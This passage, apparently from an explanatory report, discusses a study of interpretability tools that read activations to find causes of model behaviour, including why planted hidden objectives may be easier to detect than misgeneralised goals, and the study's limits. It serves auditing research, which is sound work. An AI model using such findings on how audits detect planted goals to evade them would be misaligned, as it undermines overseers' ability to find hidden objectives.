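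Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted objectives are easier to detect because narrow training leaves a concept active even when it appears nowhere in the prompt, which an auditor can notice. In natural behaviour, the cause is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. A misgeneralised goal is likely to be similar, since coins, walls and keys are all ordinary parts of the game.

All three tools read activations, but the researchers say that finding causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits. They did not test methods that trace how one feature affects another, such as attribution graphs, so the experiment does not show whether these would have improved the predictions. The study also covers only behaviours whose causes the researchers could confirm by editing the prompt. For those behaviours, an auditor can make the edit instead, which costs about $1 to $2 per investigation.
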